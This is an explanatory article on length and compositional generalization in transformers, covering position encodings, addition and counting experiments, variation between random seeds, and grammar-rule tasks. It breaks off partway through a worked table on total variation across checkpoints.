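# Why transformers that fit their training data differ on longer and recombined inputs: seeds, training time and learned algorithms

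## What does it mean to fit the training lengths and fail on longer inputs?

Length generalization is a trained model's ability to give correct answers on inputs longer than any in its training data. Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, often lack it, even on tasks that schoolchildren can extend to longer inputs without more teaching. A small transformer trained to add numbers of up to ten digits may get nearly every new ten-digit sum right but make mistakes at twelve digits. Another model, trained the same way but from different random starting values, may stay correct well past ten digits. Most of the evidence comes from small artificial tasks, such as adding, copying, sorting, counting symbols and matching brackets, because researchers can control which inputs occur in training and compute the right answer for any other input.

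### From tokens to an answer

Before a transformer processes a text, a program cuts it into a sequence of units called tokens. In one task from *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023), the input is "Compute: 5 3 7 2 6 + 1 9 1 7 ?" and the correct output is "The answer is 5 5 6 4 3." The network replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, and every later step is arithmetic on these vectors.

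Attention is the step that moves information from one place in the sequence to another. From the vector at each position the network computes a query, a key and a value, each by multiplication with a matrix of learned weights. The dot product of position i's query with position j's key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights α that add up to 1. Position i then receives the weighted average h of all the values:

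α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_t exp(q_i · k_t)

h_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j

When one weight is near 1 and the others are near 0, attention amounts to copying from a single position. The copy is never exact, because the weights are computed from exponentials, which are always above zero. *Tropical Attention* (Hashemi, Teska and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the causes of failure on long inputs, since the weights become flatter as more tokens compete. If the right token outscores every other token by 5, it gets 94% of the weight among ten tokens but 13% among a thousand.

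Each layer runs several attention steps, called heads, in parallel, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Experimental models may have one layer or eight, while large language models have dozens. Most models in this literature are decoder-only, meaning that a mask limits each position to information from itself and earlier positions. At the last position, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again, so each digit of a sum needs a separate pass.

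Training starts from random weights. The loss for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer, and after each batch the training program shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the average loss. In the binary addition experiments in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026), the training program supplies the correct earlier bits at every step, but at test time the model continues from its own output, so an early mistake can spoil the rest of a long answer.

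### Runs, seeds and scores

A run is one training from start to finish, and a checkpoint is the weights saved at one moment of it. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, chiefly the initial weights and the order of the training data, which researchers can vary separately. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, combined three sets of initial weights with five data orders on an addition task, and accuracy on long sums varied with both. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, held the data order fixed and changed only the weights. In one of the experiments by Altabaa and colleagues, each seed also had its own set of training examples. "Five seeds" therefore covers different amounts of randomness in different studies, so interpreting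 a spread between seeds requires knowing what the study varied.

In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on fresh samples drawn in the same way as the training data. When inputs are very short, many test inputs will also have appeared in training, since there are only 256 strings of eight bits. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on inputs that the training procedure would never, or almost never, produce. Hashemi and colleagues define the risk of a model h under a distribution D as its expected loss on examples drawn from D. In their definition, h generalizes from a training distribution to a different test distribution if its risk on the test distribution stays comparable to its risk on the training distribution. They don't specify how close the two risks must be, and in practice each study sets its own threshold.

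Test inputs can differ from the training data by being longer or by recombining familiar parts. Answering correctly on new combinations is called compositional generalization. In SCAN, an older benchmark that Kazemnejad and colleagues also used, models translate small commands into action sequences, so "jump twice and run left" becomes JUMP JUMP TURN_LEFT RUN. A researcher can test for compositional generalization by including "jump" and "walk twice" in the training data but saving "jump twice" for the test.

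Scoring has a large effect on how sudden a failure looks. Under exact match, the usual rule, an answer counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each digit right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, scores about 90% on ten-digit answers and 37% on hundred-digit ones, even though its accuracy per digit is the same. In 100-digit addition, Zhou and colleagues found that over 90% of the errors were single-digit mistakes, after excluding two runs with almost no correct answers. Guessing inflates scores. Random guessing on a task with two possible answers scores 50%, so Altabaa and colleagues rescale accuracy a by the chance level b, as (a − b)/(1 − b), which turns a raw 60% into 20%.

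### How a transformer represents position

A weighted average does not depend on the order of the things averaged, so a transformer with no mask and no position information would treat "3 − 1" and "1 − 3" as the same bag of tokens. Position encodings, which come in a few families, add information about order.

An absolute encoding adds to each token's vector a second vector that represents the token's position. These position vectors are either computed from sine and cosine functions or learned in training. A relative encoding changes the attention scores based only on the distance between two tokens. T5, a Google language model, learns one number per distance and uses the same number for all distances above a threshold. ALiBi, another relative encoding, subtracts a penalty proportional to distance. Rotary encoding rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so their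 dot product depends on position only through the difference between the two angles. *Distance generalization in transformers* (Nevermann and Gros, 2026) calls rotary encoding the industry standard for large language models.

A transformer can also omit the positional encoding, because the causal mask already breaks the symmetry between positions. A head that attends equally to every token up to position t gives the first token a weight of 1/t, and later steps can compute t from that weight. Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that the first layer of such a network can recover absolute positions.

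Positions not seen in training cause different problems for different encodings. If training stopped at position 20, a model with learned absolute encodings may have no vector for position 21, or, as *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (2024) points out, it may have one that still holds its random starting values. Sine and cosine encodings do give a vector for position 21, but training never adjusted the later layers to handle it. To address this, *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) numbers the tokens of short training sequences with positions sampled from a much wider range, in increasing order, so that large position values are no longer new at test time. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, sample continuous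 values for the same purpose.

To compare position encodings, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2023) trained decoder-only models of about 107 million weights from scratch on ten tasks, with five ways of handling position and three seeds for each combination. On the tasks they generated themselves, training lengths ran from 1 to 20 and test lengths up to 40. Nearly all the models were perfect or close to it up to length 20. Beyond that, models with sinusoidal absolute encodings or rotary did poorly, and those with ALiBi fell in the middle. T5's relative scheme did best among the explicit encodings, but models with no position encoding matched or beat it.

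That ranking has not held up in general. On addition, Zhou and colleagues got better extrapolation from FIRE, a relative encoding that uses a small learned network to set its dependence on distance, than from no encoding. Altabaa and colleagues compared nine encodings and found none that worked across tasks. Sinusoidal encodings extrapolated on fetching a symbol from a given position, and relative ones extrapolated on a copying task. On matching brackets of unlimited depth, only models without an encoding succeeded, and only in one seed out of five. Gatmiry and colleagues call the absence of position encodings a necessary condition for length generalization on algorithmic tasks. The sinusoidal result is hard to reconcile with that claim, though it is a mild counterexample because the positions to fetch from were always among the first twenty.

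Models can also fail at familiar positions when the distance between the tokens they must connect changes. Nevermann and Gros kept every sequence at 256 tokens, so no position was new, and trained models to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens. All the models were accurate at those delays but lost accuracy at others. Models with rotary encoding did worst, and those with no positional encoding did best.

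### Two procedures that no training example separates

In the task that Altabaa and colleagues call INDEX, the input is a row of letters followed by a number k, and the correct output is the k-th letter. Suppose the training rows have one to ten letters, so k never exceeds 10.

A lookup table solves the task with ten entries. For k = 1 it copies from position 1, for k = 2 it copies from position 2, and so on up to 10. It has no entry for 11, so the model's output there is arbitrary. For example, it might copy from position 10. A general rule copies from position k for any k.

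For the row m c t a r o b e l s and k = 4, both procedures return a. If each puts a probability of 0.999 on the letter it selects, the loss is −ln 0.999, about 0.001, in both cases. The same is true for every other row and every k from 1 to 10, so the two procedures have the same average training loss. If an eleventh letter, p, is added to the row and k = 11, the rule returns p and the table returns s.

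The two procedures would still fit the data equally well after a billion more rows of up to ten letters. An in-distribution test of any size could not separate them either, because it draws on the same rows. If training produces one procedure more often than the other, the cause must be something other than fit to the data: the initial weights, the order of the examples, the architecture, or a tendency of the training method toward certain solutions.

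The example assumes that the network can interpret the number 11. In the experiments of Altabaa and colleagues, each address is its own token, and a token that never occurred in training has no learned meaning, so even a perfect rule would fail on it. They avoided this problem by making the rows up to eight times longer than in training while keeping the addresses within the first twenty positions.

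One attention head can carry out the general rule. If position j has the key (j, j²) and the number k produces the query (2k, −1), their dot product is 2kj − j² = k² − (j − k)², so the score is highest at j = k for any row length. In *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, Zhu and Chiang (2026) trained single-layer models of this form with 20 seeds on rows of up to 51 zeros and ones. On rows ten times that length, the models averaged about 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

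Their algebra suggests that the failure occurs because training only approximates the ideal weights, and one kind of small error adds a term proportional to k² to the score of the next position. With perfect weights, that position scores 1 below the correct one. If the error term is 0.0002k², a size chosen for illustration, it is 0.52 at k = 51, the end of the training range, and the correct position still scores highest. From k = 71 on, the term exceeds 1 and the head puts most weight on the wrong position. When Zhu and Chiang changed the model so that this term could no longer grow with length, accuracy at ten times the training length rose to 85%, which supports the explanation. A network can therefore fail on long inputs even when its weights come close to the general rule, and a wrong answer at k = 100 is not enough to show that it learned a lookup table.

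Trained networks do learn competing procedures like those in the example. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies sequences in which a special trigger token appears twice and the model has to repeat the token that followed it the first time. In the training data, the stretch of filler before the first trigger is always as long as the stretch between the triggers. A network can find the earlier trigger and copy the token after it, or ignore the trigger and copy from the middle of the sequence, and both methods reach 100% training accuracy. Copying from the middle is a shortcut, a learned algorithm that works on the training distribution but fails on the wider task, in this case when the two stretches differ in length.

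Transformers can also fit their training data and fail on new combinations of familiar parts. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) trained a transformer on chains of two operations, such as one logical operation followed by another, and withheld particular pairs. Accuracy on the training chains was 88–94% whichever pair was withheld, but accuracy on the withheld pairs averaged 41.8%. The paper's proposed explanation is that approximate versions of an operation can fit all the training chains, so those chains don't determine the exact operation.

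### Looking inside the network

A model that has memorized a lookup table and one that has learned a rule can give the same answers on the training distribution, so researchers also experiment on the internals. In ablation, they replace one component's output with zeros or with its average over a dataset, then check what the model can no longer do. Gatmiry and colleagues removed the second attention layer from sorting models that were all perfect at the training length. Some runs kept their accuracy while others fell to almost zero, a strong sign that the runs had learned different algorithms.

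A linear probe is a simple classifier, a weighted sum with a threshold, that is trained to predict some quantity from the network's internal vectors, such as the number of ones so far. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at that point in an accessible form. Finding out whether the network uses it requires an intervention.

Activation patching is such an intervention. The researcher runs the model on one input and saves its internal vectors, then runs it on a second input, replaces a chosen vector with the saved one, and checks how the output changes. In the letter task, one could save vectors from a run with k = 3 and insert them one at a time into a run on the same row with k = 7. If inserting a vector changes the output to the third letter, that vector carries the address.

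Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions of patching. Inserting vectors from a correct run into a corrupted one shows which components are sufficient to restore the behavior, and inserting vectors from a corrupted run into a correct one shows which are necessary for it. The two sets can differ, partly because some networks contain backup components that take over when the usual one fails. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) adds that the choice of metric and of corruption method can change the conclusion. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that a patching result holds only for the inputs tested. An experiment with addresses 1 to 10 can therefore locate the component that carries k without showing what that component does at address 11.

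## How much do addition and counting results vary between identical training runs?

Two training runs with the same architecture, training distribution and settings, but different seeds, can differ in accuracy on long inputs by nearly 100 percentage points. In the best-known case, Zhou and colleagues trained ten copies of one model on decimal sums of up to 40 digits, each from different initial weights. All ten were perfect at the training lengths. On 100-digit sums, the best copy got more than 98% right, while others fell far short.

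### The addition recipe, worked on one sum

The models had 25 million weights in six layers and trained for 50,000 steps on 30 million sums. Each training sum added two random numbers of equal length, with every length from 1 to 40 digits equally likely. The test used 1,000 sums per length, scored by exact match.

Plain digits were not enough for this kind of extrapolation, so Zhou and colleagues changed how sums are written and how the model represents position. The sum 653 + 149 = 802 illustrates what each change does.

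The first change reverses the digits. In ordinary notation, the model has to write the 8 in 802 first, and that digit can depend on everything to its right. For example, 653 + 146 is 799, but 653 + 147 is 800. With the digits reversed, and a zero added to each number to leave room for a final carry, 653 + 149 = 802 becomes 3560 + 9410 = 2080. The model writes 2 from 3 + 9, then 0 from 5 + 4 and a carry, then 8 from 6 + 1 and a carry. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) proposed reversing the answer and proved that each output digit then requires only two input digits and the previous carry. In experiments with three-digit numbers, accuracy in the ordinary order leveled off slightly above 85% even with 10,000 examples, while models with reversed answers learned to add perfectly.

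The carry is never written out, but the model can infer it from the digit it has just written. In the tens column, 5 + 4 is 9, which would not carry. Since the answer digit there is 0, the column must have come to 10, so the hundreds column needs an extra 1. *Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) found an attention pattern that matches this method in a small trained model, which looked at the two input digits and the answer digit of the previous column. Writing the answer in reverse makes this method possible, but a model may not learn it. On sums of four numbers, *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) found that transformers learned the leading digits of the answer before the final ones, whichever order they wrote them in.

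The second change, index hints, comes from *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* by Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one behind the 100-digit result. A letter before each digit marks its column, so the reversed sum becomes a3b5c6d0 + a9b4c1d0 = a2b0c8d0. After writing the b in the answer, the model can search for the earlier b's and read off the digits that follow them, 5 and 4. An induction head, a common attention pattern that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieves the token after it, can do this search. Without hints, the model has to find the right column by position, and it often picks the wrong one. Zhou and colleagues found that models that had trained on ten digits and failed at eleven often added digits next to the correct ones.

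A 40-digit sum needs 41 hints and a 100-digit sum needs 101, and the hints would not help with long sums if the model had not seen the later ones in training. The training program therefore took each sum's hints as a consecutive stretch of an ordered list of 102 symbols, starting at a random point. Over many sums, the model sees the whole list in order, although each training sum uses only part of it.

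The other two changes concern position. With hints, a 100-digit sum takes up about 600 tokens, against about 250 for the longest training sum. Randomized positions make such large position values familiar during training. FIRE, the position encoding, adds to the attention score between position i and an earlier position j the term

b(i, j) = f( log(c(i − j) + 1) / log(c · max(L, i) + 1) )

where f is a small network and c and L are learned numbers. The fraction lies between 0 and 1 however long the sequence is, so f does not have to handle ever larger inputs as sums grow.

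The effect of each design choice depends on the others. Without index hints, FIRE models did poorly on 40-digit sums, a length they had trained on. With hints but ordinary digit order, their accuracy declined beyond 60 digits. Randomized positions helped FIRE a great deal but hurt KerpleLog, an encoding that subtracts a penalty growing with the logarithm of distance. The length models could handle also grew faster than the training length. In the best trials, models trained on up to 10 digits did not extrapolate, while those trained on up to 20, 30 and 40 digits extrapolated to 25, 45 and 100 digits respectively.

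### Ten initializations and a grid of fifteen runs

The ten FIRE runs used the same training examples in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. After 10,000 steps, their training losses were all close to zero. Neither the loss nor the accuracy on sums of up to 40 digits predicted which runs would do well on 100-digit sums. In the paper's analysis of errors over ten runs, two got almost none of the 100-digit sums right. Accuracy on long sums also fluctuated between checkpoints of a single run.

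Training with every combination of three sets of initial weights and five data orders separates the two sources of randomness. Results differed widely between data orders even when the initial weights were the same, though some initial weights gave good results under every order. Zhou and colleagues compare these weights to winning lottery tickets, referring to the hypothesis that a large network contains from the start a small part that could learn the task just as well by itself.

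Three initializations are a small sample for that conclusion. Suppose the initial weights made no difference and each run succeeded independently with probability 0.6. An initialization would then succeed under all five data orders about 8% of the time (0.6⁵), and at least one of the three would do so about 22% of the time. The grid is good evidence that data order alone can change the outcome, but weaker evidence that some initial weights make success more likely.

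Results still varied between runs with larger models and with stronger regularization (techniques that discourage overfitting). A model with 268 million weights varied about as much as the one with 25 million, and a model with only 5 million reached 80% on 100-digit sums, better than the largest one. Weight decay, which pulls all weights toward zero during training, made success slightly more likely at moderate settings, but some runs reached about 80% with almost no weight decay. Heavy dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, made extrapolation much worse.

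A few months earlier, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues had plotted 20 separate runs for each training length on addition with index hints and reversed answers. Their 50-digit test sums had the longest possible chain of carries, as in 381 + 619 = 1000. Most runs solved these perfectly once the training lengths went beyond 40 digits. Parity, which means deciding whether a string of bits has an even or odd number of ones, showed a similar change when the model wrote down a running result after each bit. Some runs trained on up to 30 bits were perfect at 50 bits, and all runs trained on up to 40 bits were. Training on longer examples can therefore raise the proportion of successful runs from some to all, at least for a fixed test length.

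The literature still treats this sensitivity as normal. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) says that success in generalizing to longer inputs depends on initial weights and learning rate, and is only ever partial in controlled experiments. Some models generalize from length 50 to 150, or from 40 to 500, but accuracy eventually falls as length increases.

### Earlier signs in recurrent networks and on parity

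Researchers found large differences between seeds before the work on transformers and addition. Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (2018), in *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, trained a small recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time and updates an internal state. The network had to replace each input symbol, drawn from a set of 40, with a group of symbols from that input symbol's own output alphabet. Each training input had 5 to 10 different symbols.

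Weber and colleagues trained the same configuration with fifty seeds. Accuracy on fresh inputs of the training kind averaged 99.85%, with a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points. On inputs of 11 to 15 symbols, the average was 32% and the standard deviation 21 points, with individual seeds ranging from 0.15% to 97.6%. The results varied this much even though the researchers had given the network some help with unusual inputs by tuning the learning rate and dropout on a separate set with repeated symbols and lengths up to 12.

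Runs that scored higher on long inputs also tended to score lower on inputs with repeated symbols, with a correlation of −0.71 across the fifty runs. The run that scored 97.6% on long inputs had the lowest score with repeated symbols, 45.7%. Another scored 1.4% on long inputs and 99.85% with repeated symbols. Accuracy on one kind of new input may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy on another, although this evidence comes from one small task and an older architecture.

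In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) further trained LaMDA, a Google transformer language model, on parity with strings of 10 to 21 bits, and tested it on strings of 3 to 40 bits. Versions with 244 million to 64 billion weights were all nearly perfect at the training lengths and failed in the same way at other lengths. When they kept the model and data fixed but changed the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples per weight update), the runs reached roughly the same in-distribution loss but very different accuracy at other lengths. In earlier research, in-distribution loss had strongly predicted out-of-distribution performance on many tasks, and Anil and colleagues concluded that length generalization is an exception.

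Their experiment varied hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training, and did not isolate the effect of the seed. Zhou and colleagues point out that even its best runs did poorly at long lengths. In contrast, the addition runs all used the same settings, and some succeeded almost completely.

Anil and colleagues also checked that new positions were not the only obstacle. They fixed every string at 30 bits, trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones, and tested with 1 to 30 ones. The model was perfect on the training range and no better than guessing overall outside it. They suspect that the network learned to count the ones and look up an answer for each count, which would not work for counts it had not seen. Fine-tuning models to write out intermediate steps did not solve the problem. Putting a few short worked examples in a pretrained model's prompt helped considerably,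 and the largest LaMDA model could then apply the same steps to problems with 20 coin flips.

### Hundreds of seeds per model size

Ten runs can show that accuracy varies widely, but they are too few to show how it is distributed. If accuracies formed one broad hump, a typical run would be mediocre. If the distribution were bimodal, most runs would fall into a cluster of successes or a cluster of failures, and mediocre runs would be rare. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained enough models to tell these cases apart, using 200 seeds for every model size on addition and 250 on counting.

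Their addition task used reversed answers and index hints, with rotary position encoding in place of FIRE. Training sums had up to 35 digits and test sums had 40, a much smaller extrapolation than from 40 to 100. In the counting task, the model receives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and has to write 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. It was trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested on sequences of 60. A general rule for counting only has to start with the first number and keep adding one until it reaches the second. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues had found that models trained on counts of up to 60 or more were nearly perfect at 150, but only when the training data mixed many lengths. Models trained on a single length did not extrapolate at all.

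For each task, Zhao and colleagues varied the number of layers and the number of attention heads per layer separately. At many sizes, accuracies on long sums formed two clusters, one low and one high, while the smallest models all failed. On addition, highly successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers for models with eight heads per layer, and at two heads per layer for models with six layers. In an appendix, they also include two-layer models among those with two clear clusters, so the exact threshold in depth is a little uncertain. On counting, no one-layer model extrapolated at any width, although all of them were nearly perfect at the training lengths. Zhao and colleagues interpret the size at which successes first appear as the minimum capacity that a task requires.

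Above that minimum, the proportion of successful addition runs rose fairly smoothly with model size, as did their average accuracy, apart from a jump between two and three layers. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if it got more than 20% of the 40-digit sums right. The most common accuracy, however, jumped from the bottom of the scale to the top at one particular size.

A made-up example shows how the average can rise modestly while the most common result jumps. Suppose failing runs score 5% and successful ones 85%. If a larger model raises the proportion of successes from 40% to 60%, the average over all runs rises from 37% to 53%, but the most common result goes from 5% to 85%. A researcher who trains one model per size could see a smooth improvement, a sudden breakthrough or a decline, depending on which runs succeeded. Zhao and colleagues found seeds with almost linear curves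 and seeds with abrupt jumps on the same task. They add that using the same seed for every size does not make the models comparable, because the initial weights it produces at one size have no meaningful relation to those at another.

The share of successful runs doesn't always rise with model size. When Zhao and colleagues widened four-layer models on the counting task, average accuracy first fell and then recovered. Average accuracy kept improving among runs that got at least half of the long sequences right, so the dip came from a temporary drop in the share of successful runs. At the largest sizes, the cluster of failing runs disappeared on counting, but some runs still failed on addition.

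Exact match could in principle create two clusters by itself, since it magnifies small differences in accuracy per digit. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a continuous measure. For each test sum they took the largest loss on any single token, and then averaged these values over all sums:

error = (1/N) Σ_x max_i L_i(x)

Here L_i(x) is the loss on the i-th token of sum x, and N is the number of test sums. The measure uses the largest loss because errors are rare, so an average over all tokens would hide one wrong digit among dozens of correct ones. It has no threshold between right and wrong, yet the addition runs still fell into separate clusters. The clusters were less distinct for counting, where the failing runs were more spread out. Even in the most bimodal counting setup, which had two layers, only about a quarter of runs failed.

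On addition, most of the spread between seeds comes from a split between runs that solve the longer sums and runs that don't, with less variation inside each group. Zhao and colleagues measured only outputs, so we can't tell from the clusters alone whether the groups learned different algorithms. A nearly correct algorithm that fails just beyond the training lengths could also produce a cluster of failures.

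### Partly reinitialized language models

Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models. They replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, then continued training the whole network on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. They did this 80 times per mixture with the 0.5-billion-weight version.

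When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 80 runs scored near 0%, far below the 25% expected from random choice, because these models did not produce answers in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, one cluster of runs stayed near 0% and the other scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored about 25% or higher. The larger model, with 1.5 billion weights, had no failing cluster at 10%, and its runs split when it had far fewer MMLU questions to learn from.

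The split again appeared on a continuous measure, the loss for the correct answer. At the 10% mixture, a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution of this loss (p < 0.001). At 5%, the runs formed clusters in loss that were not visible in accuracy. The overall training loss of the same runs formed one smooth peak, so someone monitoring only that loss would not have seen the split.

This experiment supports narrower conclusions than the synthetic ones. The models in its successful cluster mainly relearned an answer format, though they also recovered some knowledge, and the training mixture contained questions of the same type as the test. The results are therefore better evidence about uneven learning of a rare skill than about extrapolation. All the runs also started with the same pretrained weights in their lower layers, so it remains unclear how much complete pretraining runs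 would differ. Still, the results are some evidence that bimodal outcomes are not limited to toy tasks.

### What the best of ten trials hides

The 98% accuracy on 100-digit sums comes from the best of ten trials, as Zhou and colleagues state. It supports their claim that a standard transformer can extrapolate this far, but it gives little information about how well a single new run will do.

When outcomes fall into two clusters, the choice of summary can matter more than the choice of method. If 30% of runs succeed, five runs will all fail with probability 0.7⁵, or 17%, and a researcher could reasonably conclude that the method does not work. At least one of ten runs will succeed with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, so a researcher who reports the best of ten would almost always report a success. The table gives these probabilities for other success rates, assuming independent runs.

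| True share of successful runs | All of five runs fail | Median of five runs is a success | Best of ten runs is a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 1% | 65% |
| 30% | 17% | 16% | 97% |
| 50% | 3% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 70% | 0.2% | 84% | over 99.9% |

The best score from ten runs barely distinguishes a method that succeeds in half its runs from one that succeeds in 70% of them. It also favors erratic methods over steady ones. A method that scores 98% in three runs out of ten and zero in the rest ranks above one that scores 70% every time, although its average is only 29%. In their main comparison, Zhou and colleagues compare their best-of-ten curve with the values that three earlier papers reported for their own methods, so the ranking reflects differences in reporting as well as in method.

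Small samples also make success rates uncertain. If five runs out of five succeed, the true success rate could still be as low as 55% at the usual 95% confidence level. If three out of ten succeed, the margin of error on the estimated 30% is nearly 30 percentage points either way, compared with about 6 for the 200 seeds of Zhao and colleagues. Most studies of length generalization use between three and ten seeds, which is too few to estimate how often runs succeed, though enough to show that they disagree.

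Cho and colleagues report medians over eight runs, which combine two data seeds with four seeds for initial weights and training. They point out that Zhou and colleagues took the maximum separately at each test length, so the best results at 60 and 90 digits could come from different runs. Cho and colleagues' method, position coupling, gives all digits in the same column the same position number, so in 653 + 149 = 802 the 5, the 4 and the 0 share one. This aligns digits as index hints do, but without doubling the length of the text. After training on sums of up to 30 digits, one-layer models had a median accuracy above 95% on sums of up to 200 digits.

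For comparison, Cho and colleagues wrote their own version of index hints because the original code was not available. Its median runs did not extend beyond 50 digits and failed completely from 70 on. They combined the hints with position encodings other than FIRE, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reporting medians. Their own figures are also biased, because for each run they kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on 200-digit sums, their target length. Even with this advantage, the median accuracy of their six-layer models fell slightly, while the best of the eight runs remained almost perfect up to 200 digits.

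## Do tasks that recombine familiar parts show the same instability?

Some of these tasks show the same instability between seeds. On those tasks, accuracy on new combinations can also rise and fall during a single run while accuracy on familiar ones stays at 100%. The best evidence comes from two grammar tasks, for which researchers trained models from 50 seeds on the same sentences. Older benchmarks of recombination show a smaller spread between seeds, partly because their scores average over many kinds of test. Some of the disagreement between published results comes instead from how each study divided its examples into training and test sets.

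### Two rules that fit every training sentence

In question formation, a model turns a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb (do, does, don't or doesn't) to the front. The hierarchical rule, which English speakers follow, moves the main clause's auxiliary, so it depends on how phrases nest. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence.

Both rules move "does" to the front of "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", giving "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" They differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the linear rule gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

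In tense inflection, the model rewrites a past-tense sentence in the present. English past-tense verbs have the same form for singular and plural subjects, so the model has to work out which present form to use. The hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with its subject, and the linear rule makes it agree with the nearest noun before it. Both rules turn "My zebra behind the peacock smiled" into "My zebra behind the peacock smiles", because zebra and peacock are both singular. For "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", the hierarchical rule gives "smiles" and the linear rule gives "smile".

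The training sentences for both tasks are all ambiguous, meaning that the two rules give the same answer. The in-distribution test uses other ambiguous sentences, and the out-of-distribution test uses only sentences on which the rules differ. A model that follows the linear rule therefore scores 100% in distribution and 0% out of distribution, while a model that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% on both. An out-of-distribution score of 0% is a sign that the model follows a consistent rule, because guessing among the four auxiliaries would score about 25% on question formation.

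The test sentences are new combinations of familiar parts. Half of the standard training data for question formation consists of statements that the model only has to copy, and a marker word shows whether to copy a sentence or turn it into a question. Sentences like the one about the unicorn who doesn't sing can appear among the statements, because copying them does not show which auxiliary a question would move. The model therefore sees such sentences and questions made from other sentences, but never a question made from one of these.

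### Fifty seeds and the sentences that decide the rule

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small decoder-only transformers from scratch on both tasks, with 50 seeds for each version of the training data. The models had six layers for question formation and four for tense inflection, and trained for 300,000 steps. Every run reached and kept 100% in-distribution accuracy, whatever the mixture of training sentences. Out-of-distribution accuracy depended on the mixture and, for many mixtures, on the seed.

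Center-embedded sentences, in which one clause interrupts another, mattered most. For example, "who doesn't sing" separates "My unicorn" from "does move". In a right-branching sentence, such as the one about the dogs that do wait, the extra clause comes at the end. Qin and colleagues kept the question examples fixed and varied only the statements for copying. With no statements, or only right-branching ones, none of the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule. With only center-embedded statements, the runs strongly favored it.

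Their explanation starts from the training objective, which is to predict every word of a text, including the words of the statement itself. In right-branching sentences, the words just before a verb usually determine its form. But in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the choice of "does" over "do" depends on a noun four words back, and in other sentences the gap is longer or shorter. To predict such verbs, a model has to track which subject belongs to which verb, which the hierarchical rule also requires.

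*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five training objectives on five grammar tasks, with five seeds each. Only ordinary language modeling, which counts the loss on every word, gave high out-of-distribution accuracy on all five tasks. It averaged about 75% on question formation and tense inflection, with some seeds reaching 100% and others falling short. Sequence-to-sequence training, which counts the loss only on the output, had much lower out-of-distribution accuracy on most tasks, although it also reached nearly 100% in distribution.

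Small changes in the mixture had large effects. When Qin and colleagues replaced 1% of the center-embedded statements with right-branching ones, hierarchical generalization became much less likely. With 99% right-branching statements and 1% center-embedded ones, the runs consistently scored 0%, the score the linear rule produces. With no center-embedded statements, accuracy was about 25%, the level of guessing. So 500 center-embedded sentences among 50,000 were enough for the models to learn a consistent but wrong procedure for this sentence type.

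The training data for tense inflection can include center-embedded sentences, because a sentence like "The keys that unlock the cabinets are here" fits both rules. When 5% of the training sentences were center-embedded, most seeds scored below chance on unambiguous sentences with a prepositional phrase between subject and verb, and about at chance on unambiguous center-embedded sentences. At 50%, most seeds succeeded on both.

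### Measuring a run that does not settle

Even with a favorable mixture, some runs did not end near 0% or 100%. Their out-of-distribution accuracy kept rising and falling, while their loss and in-distribution accuracy were stable and looked like those of every other run. To measure this, Qin and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps and computed the total variation, the average size of the change in out-of-distribution accuracy from one checkpoint to the next:

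TV = (1/|T|) Σ_t |Acc_t − Acc_(t−1)|

Here Acc_t is the accuracy at checkpoint t and |T| is the number of changes in the sum. Suppose two runs have these accuracies at six successive checkpoints:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Sum of changes | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0% | 30% | 70% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30 + 40 + 30 + 0 + 0 = 100 | 100 / 5 = 20 points |
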